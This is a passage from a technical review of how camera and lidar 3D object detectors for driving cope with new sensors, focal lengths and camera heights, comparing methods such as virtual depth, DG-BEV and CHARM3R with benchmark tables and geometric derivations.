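Fine-tuning only the backbone and neck beat fine-tuning every layer by just 0.5 points on the bus and 0.6 on the robotaxi. It also saves little, because those parts hold 95% of the network's five million parameters. Changing only the head was clearly worse, lowering mAP on the bus data from 64.5 to 63.2. Adjusting just the last layers will therefore probably do little to adapt a detector to a new sensor.

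The best overall method raised the average score, mostly through gains on buses and bicycles, but it lowered pedestrian AP on the bus from 65.0 with direct transfer to 62.6.

### How much labelled data the new sensor needs

Fine-tuning on 10% of the bus data, at most 1,300 frames, closed 98% of the gap to the target-trained detector, bringing mAP within 0.2 points. Wei and colleagues found something similar for the change from Waymo Open to nuScenes. After distillation on thinned Waymo scans, they fine-tuned PointPillars with 5% of the nuScenes labels, about 1,400 frames. AP rose from 19.1 to 26.6, higher than that of a detector trained from scratch on all the nuScenes labels.

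Labels beyond the first 10% helped in both cases. PointPillars reached 28.7 with 10% of the nuScenes labels and 31.3 with all of them. On the bus, going from 10% to 100% of the data raised AP by less than one point for cars, but from 70.9 to 82.1 for other buses. A small labelled set seems to be enough for classes that the old detector already handles well, so additional labelling is better spent on the classes that direct transfer damages most.

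## Why a new focal length makes a camera detector misjudge distance

Camera detectors, unlike lidar detectors, infer distance from cues that depend on the focal length. If engineers fit a longer lens and leave the network unchanged, the network will tend to underestimate every object's distance by the same percentage.

### How the distance error arises

In the pinhole model, an object of height H at depth z is h = f · H / z pixels tall. A network trained at a single focal length, f_train, never has to take f into account. It can simply learn that a car h pixels tall is at a depth of f_train · H / h. On a camera with focal length f_test, the car is f_test · H / z pixels tall, so the network predicts

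z_predicted = f_train · H / (f_test · H / z) = z · f_train / f_test

Suppose the training camera had a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the new one has 1,500. A car 1.5 m high and 45 m away is 50 pixels tall in the new image. In the training images, cars 50 pixels tall were 30 m away, so the network places this one at 30 m, which is 15 m too close. If the cameras were swapped, a car at 30 m would appear to be at 45 m, and the vehicle might brake too late.

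The sideways position changes too, because detectors usually compute it from the pixel position and the predicted depth. If the car at 45 m is 3 m to the right of the camera's axis and the detector predicts a depth of 30 m, it places the box 2 m to the right, which moves the box toward the camera along the line of sight.

A detector that estimates depth from the point where an object touches the road makes the same mistake. On a flat road, with a level camera at height C, that point appears f · C / z pixels below the horizon. The formula for object height has the same form, so the predicted depth is wrong by the same factor, and comparing the two cues wouldn't reveal the error.

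Even small changes in focal length matter under a strict IoU threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, a 4.5 m car can be misplaced along its length by at most 79 cm, which is 2.6% of the distance at 30 m and 1.3% at 60 m. Such errors are hard to spot in the image. In *OMNI3D*, Brazil, Kumar and colleagues (2023) moved a box away from the camera by up to its own length. At one of these shifts, the true and shifted boxes had an IoU of 0.63 in the image but only 0.01 in 3D.

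Many recent monocular detectors include the size formula explicitly. They predict the object's real height, divide it by the height of its 2D box and multiply by the focal length from the camera's calibration. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, point out that this gives the distance to the nearest part of the object, not its centre. They add the missing half-depth of the box:

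z = f · H / h + (L / 2) · |sin γ| + (W / 2) · |cos γ|

L and W are the object's length and width, and γ is the angle between its length and the image plane. For a 4.5 m car seen from behind, the correction is 2.25 m. On KITTI, the correction raised AP from 24.7 to 26.2. A version that predicted depth without the formula reached 23.8.

### Resizing, cropping and field of view

Resizing an image changes its focal length in pixels, so the mismatch depends on the size of the images fed to the network as well as the lenses. Wang and colleagues shrank both nuScenes and Waymo images to a width of 704 pixels. At that width, the focal length of the main nuScenes cameras falls from 1,250 to 550 pixels and that of the Waymo cameras from 2,050 to about 750. By the formula above, a network trained on nuScenes would place a Waymo car that is 30 m away at 22 m. This 8 m error exceeds the nuScenes benchmark's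 loosest matching limit of 4 m.

Engineers can also remove the mismatch by resizing the images. Shrinking images from the 1,500-pixel camera to two thirds of their width and height brings the effective focal length back to 1,000 pixels. The car at 45 m is then 33 pixels tall, as it would have been in the training data. This needs no retraining, but it discards the extra detail from the longer lens.

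Cropping keeps an object's size in pixels but narrows the field of view, which for an image w pixels wide is

θ = 2 · arctan( w / (2f) )

A 1,600-pixel-wide image covers 77° at a focal length of 1,000 pixels and 56° at 1,500. Shrinking the second image to two thirds of its width reduces its focal length to 1,000 pixels, but it still covers only 56°. Cropping an image and enlarging what remains to the original size imitates a longer lens but adds no detail.

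### Camera parameters as extra input

An early remedy was to give the network the camera's parameters along with the image. Facil, Ummenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *CAM-Convs*, did this for networks that estimate the depth of every pixel. They added several maps to the image features, each with one value per position. Two of the maps contain the horizontal and vertical distance from the image centre, in pixels. Two more convert these distances into viewing angles:

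angle map = arctan( distance from image centre / f )

The last pair of maps gives the position relative to the image borders, from −1 to 1. These maps let a network learn how depth depends on focal length, image centre and image size. CoIn3D uses a related map, of inverse focal lengths, for detectors with several cameras.

To isolate the camera's effect, Facil and colleagues used 360° images of building interiors to render the same rooms with different virtual cameras. They also tested a simpler correction, which multiplies all training depths by f_n / f, where f is the camera's focal length and f_n is a fixed reference focal length. The correction then reverses this scaling after prediction.

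A network trained without any correction on images with focal lengths of 72 and 128 pixels had a root-mean-square depth error of 86 cm on images with a focal length of 64 pixels. Rescaling the depths reduced the error to 39 cm, close to the 38 cm of a network trained at 64 pixels. Adding more varied cameras to the training data therefore doesn't help by itself, because the same object size in the image then corresponds to several depths.

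The extra maps helped most with a camera whose image size and focal length were both outside the training range. They reduced the error on that camera from 44 cm to 29 cm, compared with 31 cm for a network trained on it.

Wang and colleagues did not get similar results when they added the maps to a driving detector and trained it only on nuScenes. The maps raised its mAP on Waymo only from 0.040 to 0.045. This is probably because one dataset has too few different cameras for the network to learn what the maps mean.

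### Predicting depth for a virtual camera

Engineers can design the detector so that the network doesn't have to learn the effect of focal length. The network predicts the depth an object would have if a standard, virtual camera had taken the picture, and simple arithmetic converts this to the actual depth in metres.

Brazil and colleagues needed such a method because OMNI3D combines 234,000 images from six indoor and outdoor datasets, with focal lengths from 518 to 1,708 pixels. Their detector, Cube R-CNN, predicts a virtual depth z_v:

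z_v = z · (f_v / f) · (I / I_v)

Here f and I are the focal length and height of the real image, and f_v and I_v are those of the virtual one. The formula follows from resizing the image to height I_v, which changes its focal length to f · I_v / I. The object is then the same size in pixels as it would be at depth z_v in front of the virtual camera.

In the earlier example, both cameras have the same image height. If the virtual focal length is 1,000 pixels, the car 45 m from the 1,500-pixel camera has a virtual depth of 30 m. The network can therefore predict 30 m, consistent with its training, and the software multiplies by 1.5 to get 45 m. The method changes only the training targets and this final multiplication, so it works with almost any network, but it requires the correct focal length for every image.

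The best evidence here for virtual depth comes from training on several datasets at once. *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Kumar and Liu, 2026) trained the detector MonoCoP on KITTI and nuScenes, separately and together.

| Training of MonoCoP | AP on KITTI | AP on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset at a time | 24.0 | 7.4 |
| Both together | 17.3 | 6.2 |
| Both together, with virtual depth | 23.2 | 7.4 |

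Training on the combined datasets without a correction lowered accuracy on both. Virtual depth recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but the additional data still didn't improve it. Both cameras appeared in the training data, so this experiment doesn't test an unfamiliar camera.

### Depth without the focal length in a bird's-eye-view detector

Wang and colleagues did test unfamiliar cameras. Their method, DG-BEV, extends BEVDepth, a bird's-eye-view detector that first estimates depth in each camera image. DG-BEV predicts a scaled depth d instead of the metric depth d_m:

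d = (s / c) · d_m, with s = √( 1/f_x² + 1/f_y² )

f_x and f_y are the horizontal and vertical focal lengths in pixels, and c is the value of s for a reference camera. With equal horizontal and vertical focal lengths, this reduces to d = d_m · f_ref / f, the same correction as virtual depth for images of equal height. During training, the method also resizes images at random and updates their focal lengths to match, so the network practises on objects at many scales.

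DG-BEV also warps the training images slightly, as if the cameras had turned, and adjusts the cameras' recorded orientation to match. In addition, it groups images by focal length and trains the image features so that a classifier can't tell which group an image came from.

The table gives mAP and then NDS\* for vehicles, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Trained on → tested on | Direct transfer | CAM-Convs | DG-BEV | Target-trained |
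|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 0.040 / 0.178 | 0.045 / 0.185 | 0.297 / 0.415 | 0.552 / 0.649 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 0.032 / 0.133 | 0.038 / 0.215 | 0.303 / 0.472 | 0.475 / 0.587 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 0.112 / 0.296 | 0.145 / 0.316 | 0.287 / 0.437 | 0.602 / 0.684 |
| Lyft → nuScenes | 0.102 / 0.213 | 0.098 / 0.181 | 0.268 / 0.374 | 0.401 / 0.482 |

Direct transfer between nuScenes and Waymo failed almost completely, as expected from the size of the calculated distance error. DG-BEV closed between 36% and 61% of the gap in mAP. In the transfer from nuScenes to Waymo, scaling the depth alone raised mAP from 0.040 to 0.272, 90% of the method's total gain. Focal length was therefore the main reason for the failure, even though the two datasets also differ in streets, labels and camera positions.

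When a detector trained on Waymo was tested on nuScenes, CAM-Convs raised NDS\* by 0.082 but barely changed mAP. Almost all of the NDS\* gain came from more accurate box sizes for the few vehicles that the detector found.

About half of the gap from nuScenes to Waymo remained, and much of it is probably due to causes other than focal length. Camera orientation is one of them. In the transfer from nuScenes to Lyft, making small random changes to camera pitch during training raised mAP from 0.242 to 0.293. Wang and colleagues suggest that this partly compensates for differences in camera height.

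### What rescaling cannot repair

Rescaling corrects the average distance estimate but adds no detail to the image. At 45 m, a car 1.5 m high is 50 pixels tall at a focal length of 1,500 pixels and 33 pixels tall at 1,000. An error of one pixel in its measured height shifts the estimated distance by about 0.9 m at the longer focal length and 1.4 m at the shorter one. Enlarging the image from the shorter focal length makes the car 50 pixels tall again, but the new pixels are interpolated, so the distance estimate remains just as uncertain.

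Rescaling also multiplies the network's errors by the same factor. If a detector misjudges a virtual depth of 30 m by 1 m, the error after conversion to 45 m is 1.5 m. With a shorter lens, the virtual depth can exceed any in the training data. For a network trained at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 60 m from a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels looks like one at 120 m.

A narrower field of view creates a separate problem because it leaves out objects at the sides and surroundings that help the network judge distance. In tests by Facil and colleagues, a network trained at a focal length of 128 pixels had an error of 57 cm on images with a focal length of 64 pixels, even after its depths were rescaled, compared with 38 cm for a network trained at 64 pixels. The first network's training images covered 90° horizontally, whereas the test images covered 127°.

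Some distance cues depend on where an object appears in the image. With a focal length of 1,250 pixels and a camera 1.5 m high, the road lies 63 pixels below the horizon at 30 m and 94 pixels below it at 20 m. If a network relied only on the image row, a crop that shifted the picture by 31 pixels could make it place an object at 20 m when the true distance is 30 m, and rescaling by focal length would not correct this error.

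In practice, detectors seem to rely less on absolute position than this example assumes. Zhang, Kumar and Liu report that on KITTI, shifting the image centre by 200 pixels reduced accuracy only slightly, while changing the focal length by the same amount reduced it much more. They argue that modern networks largely compensate for a shifted image.

### When the calibration values are wrong

All these corrections depend on the focal length that engineers supply. In *MonoMIP*, Ulurak and Kıraç (2026) tested what happens when that value is slightly wrong. They changed only the calibration given to the detectors and left the KITTI images unchanged, so the test imitates a calibration error rather than a new lens.

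The paper's own detector, MonoMIP, uses calibration to estimate depth with the size formula plus a learned correction, and to project image features onto four horizontal planes between the road and roughly the height of a car roof. The table shows AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The published scores with correct calibration are 22.3 for MonoDGP, 23.7 for MonoCoP and 25.8 for MonoMIP.

| Detector and part that received the wrong value | Focal length 2.5% too low | Focal length 2.5% too high |
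|---|---|---|
| MonoDGP, whole network | 15.8 | 14.3 |
| MonoCoP, whole network | 15.9 | 14.7 |
| MonoMIP, whole network | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| MonoMIP, size formula only | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| MonoMIP, horizontal planes only | 24.4 | 23.6 |

With an error of 2.5%, the detectors lost between 29% and 45% of their published AP. A loss this large fits the geometry, since 2.5% of 30 m is 75 cm and the strict threshold allows an error of at most 79 cm for a typical car. Most of MonoMIP's loss came from the size formula. Building the focal length into a detector helps it adapt to another camera, but any error in the focal length then carries over directly to the estimated distance.

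Zhang, Kumar and Liu found similar sensitivity with simulated cameras. MonoCoP's AP fell from 22.5 to 20.5 when the focal length was off by 5 pixels, and to 15.4 when it was off by 15 pixels. These errors are about 0.7% and 2% of the original focal length, which appears to be 750 pixels because the unperturbed scores match those for that value.

Ulurak and Kıraç also gave MonoMIP a false camera height by moving all four planes up or down together. The assumed height on KITTI is 1.65 m.

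| Error in camera height | −20 cm | −10 cm | None | +10 cm | +20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP for cars | 22.0 | 23.5 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.2 |

A 10 cm (6%) error in the camera's height would shift a point on the road from 30 m to about 32 m. It reduced MonoMIP's AP by only 9% to 12%, far less than the 2.5% error in focal length did, probably because the planes only refine a distance that the size formula has already estimated. The losses are still well beyond chance, as the standard deviation across ten training runs of MonoMIP was only 0.3 points. This test does not cover a camera that is actually mounted higher, which would also record a different image. The detector CHARM3R addresses that case.

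### Recent detectors on unfamiliar cameras

Zhang, Kumar and Liu designed their detector, MonoIA, to handle focal lengths outside its training data. For each of four training focal lengths, a language model writes 24 short descriptions of how the lens affects the picture. CLIP, a network that links text and images, converts the descriptions into vectors, and MonoIA adds the average vector to its image features. For a new focal length, MonoIA uses the average vector of the closest training focal length if it is within 32 pixels, and otherwise interpolates between the vectors of the two closest.

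The tests used KITTI images altered to imitate focal lengths from 600 to 1,400 pixels. One MonoIA model was trained on four of these focal lengths together, while each of the other detectors had a separate version for each of the four. The table gives AP for cars at a threshold of 0.7 for some of these focal lengths.

| Focal length (pixels) | In training data | MonoDETR | MonoCoP | MonoIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
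| 600 | no | 14.1 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| 700 | yes | 19.2 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| 800 | no | 17.9 | 21.4 | 22.9 |
| 900 | yes | 18.9 | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| 1,000 | no | 15.1 | 17.7 | 22.7 |
| 1,100 | yes | 16.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| 1,200 | no | 12.3 | 13.5 | 20.5 |
| 1,300 | yes | 14.2 | 18.5 | 21.2 |
| 1,400 | no | 7.5 | 11.1 | 17.0 |

Over all 13 unfamiliar focal lengths, MonoIA averaged 21.6 and MonoCoP 17.1. MonoCoP still did much better than the uncorrected formula would predict. With that formula, a network trained at 700 pixels and used at 600 would place a car at 30 m about 5 m too far away, so hardly any box could pass the strict threshold. MonoCoP scored 18.2, probably because its depth formula contains the focal length. The remaining loss must come from other parts of the network, such as the features that estimate an object's size.

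Unfamiliarity with the new focal length explains only part of the decline. MonoCoP reached 23.9 when trained and tested at a focal length of 700 pixels but only 18.5 when trained and tested at 1,300. The longer simulated lenses show a narrower part of the scene and add no real detail.

It's less clear whether MonoIA needs the language descriptions. On ordinary KITTI images, its AP fell from 24.4 to 22.2 when a simple layer took the focal length as a number instead of a description. But the tests at unfamiliar focal lengths did not include a detector with virtual depth, which would be a simpler solution. Those tests also used altered images from one dataset, so they are weaker evidence about real lens changes than the transfers between datasets.

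Other recent detectors accept images with many different intrinsics, but their main results don't measure performance on unfamiliar cameras. MonoPCA, the detector from *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, reached an AP of 35.0 on the outdoor part of OMNI3D, compared with 32.2 for DetAny3D and 31.9 for Cube R-CNN. The training and test images come from the same datasets, and each AP is an average over loose IoU thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50.

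*WildDet3D* (2026) reports that its detector scored 36.4 AP on all of OMNI3D when given the correct 2D boxes, two points above DetAny3D. The score rose to 45.8 when the detector also received a sparse set of measured depths. The improvement was greatest on indoor datasets recorded with depth sensors, so it may be smaller on the road. Still, it suggests that distance remains the main difficulty for a detector that has only an image.

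## What happens when a camera is mounted higher or lower

Raising a camera moves nearby objects further in the image than distant ones, and no single resize or crop can undo that, whereas engineers can reverse a change in focal length by resizing because it scales the whole image by one factor. Ulurak and Kıraç's MonoMIP test used false camera heights with unchanged images, so it left out this uneven shift between near and distant objects.

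### How far objects move in the image

For a level camera, the coordinate Y in the pinhole model is a point's distance below the camera. A point on a flat road has Y = H, the height of the camera. Mounting the camera higher by ΔH adds ΔH to the Y of every point and leaves its depth z unchanged. The formula v = f · Y / z + cy then gives the shift in image row:

Δv = f · ΔH / z

If a camera with a focal length of 1,250 pixels is raised from 1.5 m to 2.26 m above the road, a car 10 m away appears 95 pixels lower in the image, while one 60 m away appears only 16 pixels lower. The rear of each car stays the same size in pixels.

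A network trained at one camera height can learn to turn image position directly into distance. An object touches the road f · H / z pixels below the horizon at the old height and f · (H + ΔH) / z pixels below it at the new one. A network that uses only this cue therefore predicts

z_predicted = z · H / (H + ΔH)

With the raised camera, the model estimates that a car 30 m away is about 20 m away. Lowering the camera from 1.5 m to 0.8 m instead increases the estimate for the same car to 56 m.

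At least one network uses position in this way. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) studied MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI to estimate the depth of every pixel. They pasted cars into KITTI images and varied the cars' size and position separately. When they changed only the position, MonoDepth still estimated the distance fairly well, though with more scatter. When they changed only the size, the estimated distance stayed the same.

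MonoDepth also corrected only partly for the camera's tilt. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped images at different heights to imitate a tilt of 2° to 3°, the horizon implied by the estimated depths moved by 71% of the true shift, which changed the estimated distances to obstacles.

Raising the camera moves objects away from the horizon in the image, so a network that measures position relative to the horizon makes errors. Zhang, Kumar and Liu found that shifting the image centre hardly affects modern detectors, but that shift moves the horizon along with the objects, so their finding does not extend to camera height.

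### Depth from the ground plane

If the new camera height is known, software can use the contact point without learning anything about distance. Solving the pinhole formula for a point on a flat road gives

z = f · H / (v_b − v_0)

where v_b is the image row of the object's bottom point and v_0 is the row of the image centre, which is also the horizon for a level camera. After a change of mounting height, engineers only have to enter the new value of H.

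The formula is sensitive to small errors in the image, especially when the camera is low. For a camera 1.5 m high with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a one-pixel error in locating the bottom of a car 30 m away changes the estimated distance by about 48 cm. At a height of 0.8 m, the same error changes the estimate by 90 cm, because the road between near and far objects covers fewer rows of the image.

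Tilt matters even more than height. If the camera points 1° further down than the software assumes, objects appear 22 pixels too high, and the car at 30 m seems to be at 46 m. If it points 1° too far up, the car seems to be at 22 m. Van Dijk and de Croon found that slopes and the recording car's suspension shift the horizon by up to about 10 pixels in ordinary KITTI images. The formula can include a known tilt, but a fixed calibration value can't account for tilt that changes as the car drives.

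### A detector tested from robot height to truck height

*CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how camera height affects monocular detectors in the CARLA simulator. Each detector was trained on 25,000 images from a camera at car height, then tested on 5,000 images per height from another simulated town. The test heights ranged from 70 cm below the training camera, as on a small delivery robot, to 76 cm above it, as on a truck. Only the camera height differed between the test sets, so changes in lens, weather or car size can't explain the drops in performance.

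The main detector in these tests was GUP Net, from *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021). The table compares its AP at each height with that of a target-trained GUP Net. The depth error is the average of predicted minus true depth, so a negative value means the predicted boxes are, on average, too close to the camera.

| Camera height | AP at IoU 0.7 | AP at IoU 0.5 | Mean depth error | Target-trained AP at 0.7 / 0.5 |
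|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m lower | 9.5 | 41.7 | +0.53 m | 71.0 / 83.9 |
| as in training | 53.8 | 76.5 | +0.03 m | 53.8 / 76.5 |
| 0.76 m higher | 7.2 | 41.0 | −0.63 m | 62.3 / 84.0 |

At the strict threshold of 0.7, the domain gap is 87% for the lower camera and 88% for the higher one. At 0.5, it is 50% and 51%. The looser threshold allows a box to be up to 1.5 m off along the length of a 4.5 m car, about twice the error allowed at 0.7, so many of the boxes that fail the strict test are still close to the right car. But about half of the achievable AP is missing even at 0.5, so strict scoring explains only part of the loss.

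The signs of the depth errors agree with the derivation, since objects look too near from a higher camera and too far from a lower one. However, the size of the errors differs from the roughly 10 m that a network using only the contact point would be wrong by for a car at 30 m. GUP Net's design probably explains much of the difference. According to *GUPNet++* (2023), which describes a later version, GUP Net uses the size formula, which relies on an object's real height and its height in the image. Neither changes when the camera moves up, although the network may estimate them less accurately in unfamiliar images.

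The average also understates the individual errors, because it covers only boxes that fit the object well in the image and because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If every box were 63 cm too near and otherwise perfect, a car seen from behind would still pass the 0.7 threshold, with an IoU of 0.75. AP fell to 7.2, so many boxes must have been off by much more than the average.

The target-trained detectors scored higher at both extreme heights than at car height. A higher camera sees over obstacles, which might account for the 62.3, but Kumar and colleagues have no explanation for the 71.0 at the lower height. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for low cameras in another CARLA study, *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*. They trained and tested six detectors with cameras placed as on an SUV and, 50 cm lower, as on a subcompact car.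 With the lower cameras, mAP was 3.4 points worse on average, which they attribute to more occlusion. The domain gaps above may therefore be somewhat too large, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them, because GUP Net still lost 82% and 87% compared with its own AP at car height.

### Which part of the box is wrong

To find the source of the loss, Kumar and colleagues replaced parts of GUP Net's predicted boxes with the true values from the nearest real object within 4 m, then recomputed AP. The table gives AP at a threshold of 0.7.

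| Values replaced with the truth | 0.70 m lower | As in training | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| sideways position | 16.0 | 62.2 | 12.7 |
| vertical position | 13.6 | 59.6 | 10.7 |
| depth | 34.8 | 70.0 | 39.0 |
| all three coordinates | 65.4 | 82.4 | 80.7 |
| size | 10.3 | 56.2 | 7.2 |
| coordinates and size | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| coordinates, size and heading | 78.4 | 85.2 | 82.3 |

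Depth is the largest single source of error, but correcting it alone recovers less than half as much as correcting all three coordinates. The wrong depth probably also causes some of the sideways and vertical error.

Moving the camera mainly made GUP Net put its boxes in the wrong place. The last row shows that it still detected most of the cars. With every part of the matched boxes corrected, AP at the new heights came within 7 points of the result at car height. Correcting boxes can't restore a car that has no box nearby, so AP would have stayed low if GUP Net had missed many cars.

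### Averaging two depth estimates

Kumar and colleagues designed CHARM3R to reduce this error without training on images from the new height. It keeps the original detector's depth estimate and adds a second one from the ground-plane formula. That formula requires the point where the centre of the 3D box's underside appears in the image. To find it, the network takes the projected centre of the 3D box, shifts it down by half the height of the 2D box, and applies a learned correction for perspective. CHARM3R then takes the simple average of the two depths, in both training and use.

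The table compares this design with some of the alternatives tested on GUP Net. Each cell gives AP at a threshold of 0.7, then at 0.5.

| Source of depth | 0.70 m lower | As in training | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 9.5 / 41.7 | 53.8 / 76.5 | 7.2 / 41.0 |
| Ground plane only | 1.0 / 14.2 | 26.6 / 52.0 | 5.4 / 31.4 |
| Average of two separately trained models | 12.9 / 49.9 | 47.7 / 76.3 | 18.4 / 54.4 |
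| Average with learned weights | 8.3 / 38.6 | 56.5 / 76.8 | 9.5 / 43.1 |
| CHARM3R | 19.5 / 53.4 | 55.7 / 74.5 | 27.3 / 62.0 |
| Target-trained | 71.0 / 83.9 | 53.8 / 76.5 | 62.3 / 84.0 |

CHARM3R doubled AP at the lower height and nearly quadrupled it at the higher one. These gains are much larger than the variation between training runs. Across three runs, the original detector scored between 7.2 and 10.8 at the higher camera position, and CHARM3R scored between 27.3 and 30.0. A second detector, DEVIANT, improved by similar amounts.

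However, most of the loss in AP remains. At the strict threshold, CHARM3R closed 16% of the gap to the target-trained detector for the lower camera and 37% for the higher one. At 0.5, it closed 28% and 49%. Its mean depth error was below 10 cm at both heights (the paper prints the signs differently in two tables), so its distances were almost right on average, but removing a shift common to all the depth estimates doesn't remove the scatter in individual estimates.

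The ground-plane estimate performed badly alone, even at the training height. When the network learned how to weight the two estimates, it gave the ground plane little weight because all the training images came from one height, where the original estimate is more accurate. It then behaved almost like the original detector when the camera moved, which is why a fixed average is useful.

Giving the network more information about the camera helped little, for a similar reason. Kumar and colleagues tried Plücker embeddings, which describe each pixel's line of sight in space and so include the camera's position. AP was 8.4 at the lower height and 10.1 at the higher one. The network was trained with only one camera position, so it could not learn to interpret the embeddings for a different one. The focal-length maps of CAM-Convs failed in the same way when Wang and colleagues trained on a single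 dataset. UniDrive, which warps images from the new viewpoint towards the old one, reached an AP of at most 12.3.

Training on more camera heights helped only at the heights included. Kumar and colleagues trained GUP Net on images from both car height and 70 cm lower. The model improved at the lower height but still failed at 76 cm above car height.

### The error in the proof

Kumar and colleagues argue that averaging the two depth estimates works because their errors go in opposite directions, and they offer a proof for each. Theorem 2, which covers the original estimate, assumes that predicted depth decreases linearly as an object's centre moves down the image. Under this assumption, raising the camera makes the predicted depth too small. The assumption is a simplification, but the measured errors go in the same direction.

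Theorem 1 states that the ground-plane estimate becomes too large when the camera rises. On a flat road with a level camera, this is wrong if the bottom point is located correctly and the software has the new height. At the old height H, the bottom point lies f · H / z pixels below the horizon. Raising the camera moves it down by another f · ΔH / z pixels, and the formula gives

z_ground = f · (H + ΔH) / ( f · H / z + f · ΔH / z ) = z

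The estimate is exact at every camera height. The proof reaches a different result because it drops the second term in the denominator, on the grounds that ΔH is small compared with the distance z. But the first term is also divided by z, so ΔH should be compared with H. For a camera raised from 1.5 m to 2.26 m, the dropped term is 51% as large as the one that remains. Without it, the formula gives a distance of about 45 m for a car that is 30 m away.

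The ground-only detector's measured errors were +0.55 m for the higher camera and −0.80 m for the lower one. They have the signs the theorem predicts but are far smaller than 15 m. On flat ground, they must come from misplaced bottom points. An error of less than two pixels is enough to shift the estimated position of a car at 30 m by 0.55 m. The network would produce both signs if it placed the bottom point slightly too close to where it would have been at the old camera height, which is plausible because it had trained only at that height.

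In these tests, the two kinds of error cancelled and CHARM3R improved AP, whether or not the proof holds. But if the ground-plane error comes from what the network has learned, its size and direction could differ in another detector or on other roads, and geometry doesn't guarantee that averaging will help there.

### Changes of height, tilt and forward position

Most of the images in the CHARM3R tests come from an earlier project, *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues, 2023), which studied networks that mark the areas occupied by vehicles on a top-down map. The networks were scored by the IoU between the marked and true areas, which doesn't require a separate, accurate box for each car. Klinghoffer and colleagues used one front camera and first varied its height, pitch (up or down tilt) and yaw (sideways rotation) in CARLA.

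Camera height affected two networks differently. Lift Splat Shoot (LSS) uses the camera's parameters to project image features into 3D, then adds up all features in each vertical column. A feature at the wrong height usually stays in the right column, and a higher camera reduced the accuracy of LSS relatively little. Cross View Transformers (CVT), which takes the camera parameters as an additional input and has to learn how to use them, lost more accuracy. Every training image had the same extrinsics, so CVT had learned to ignore them, and its accuracy fell only because the images were unfamiliar. Changes in pitch clearly reduced the accuracy of both networks.

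For a second experiment, Klinghoffer and colleagues trained CVT on 30,000 real images from a sedan and tested it in NVIDIA DRIVE Sim, a more realistic simulator. They compared four approaches:

| Camera change | Correct new extrinsics | Old extrinsics | Random extrinsics in training | Synthesised views in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.155 | – |
| tilted by −10° | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.126 | 0.165 |
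| tilted by −5° | 0.037 | 0.141 | 0.128 | 0.161 |
| tilted by +5° | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.173 |
| 1.5 m change in forward position | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.150 | 0.174 |
| 0.2 m higher | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.145 | 0.177 |
| 0.8 m higher | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.132 | 0.214 |

When the camera was mounted 80 cm higher, CVT failed almost completely with the correct extrinsics, but with the old, wrong ones it scored as well as it had before the change. In this experiment, unfamiliar camera parameters hurt performance more than unfamiliar images did. CVT had learned to use the calibration values because they varied slightly among the real cars, but its training data had no values so far from the usual ones. The old extrinsics helped much less with large tilts, perhaps because a tilt moves every object in the image by a similar amount, including distant ones.

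The last column shows the results of a remedy that needs no images from the new vehicle. A network estimates the depth in each training image and stretches the image over a 3D surface. Software then renders this surface from the new camera position, and the existing labels remain usable. Klinghoffer and colleagues replaced 25%, 50% or all of the training images with such views and retrained CVT. The table gives the best of the three results, which slightly favours the remedy in the comparison. The best result always came from replacing 25% or 50% of the images, probably because the rendered images contain flaws.

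This raised IoU from 0.030 to 0.177, averaged over the six changes. Using the old extrinsics achieved about two thirds of that gain without any retraining. For the height changes, using the old extrinsics did nearly as well as synthesised views at 20 cm but clearly worse at 80 cm.

All of these scores are low, even without a camera change. Klinghoffer and colleagues attribute this to test scenes with few and distant vehicles, and to training on real images but testing on simulated ones. They also had no network trained on real images from each new position, so the 0.170 in the first row is only a rough reference. On unfamiliar cameras, the network without synthesised views tended to predict nonexistent vehicles close to the car. This differs from GUP Net's misplaced boxes, but AP or IoU alone would not distinguish the two failures.

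Training on a mixture of viewpoints worked well in this study. CVT trained on original images and three kinds of synthesised views reached an average IoU of 0.19 over the six changed positions, and 0.178 on the three it had not trained on. In one of those three, the camera was 80 cm above its original position, while the highest training view was only 20 cm above it. This seems to conflict with GUP Net's failure above the heights in its training data. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because a predicted area on a map gets partial credit for overlapping the true one, while a predicted box counts as wrong if its IoU is below 0.7. The mixture also varied tilt and forward position, whereas GUP Net trained on just two heights.

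### Evidence from real vehicles

Camera positions vary across real vehicle fleets. Pineiro Monteagudo observed this in data from the fleet-management company Verizon Connect, but used synthetic images to study its effect. Isolating the effect on real roads would require two complete sets of cameras at different heights on one vehicle, recording at the same time. Embacher and colleagues found no public dataset of this kind in 2025. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues also used simulation to compare 14 camera rigs in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026), and left real data to future work.

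Kumar and colleagues ran one test entirely on real images. They trained GUP Net on nuScenes, where the front camera is 1.51 m above the ground, and tested it on CODa, a dataset from a campus robot with its camera at 0.75 m. AP for cars at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.02 out of 100. CHARM3R raised it to 0.30, but a detector trained on CODa reached 28.6. On nuScenes, CHARM3R lowered AP from 18.4 to 14.8. The test doesn't show how much of the failure on CODa came from camera height, because the two datasets also differ in cameras, locations and typical objects. The scores of 0.02 and 0.30 are also too close to zero to support CHARM3R.

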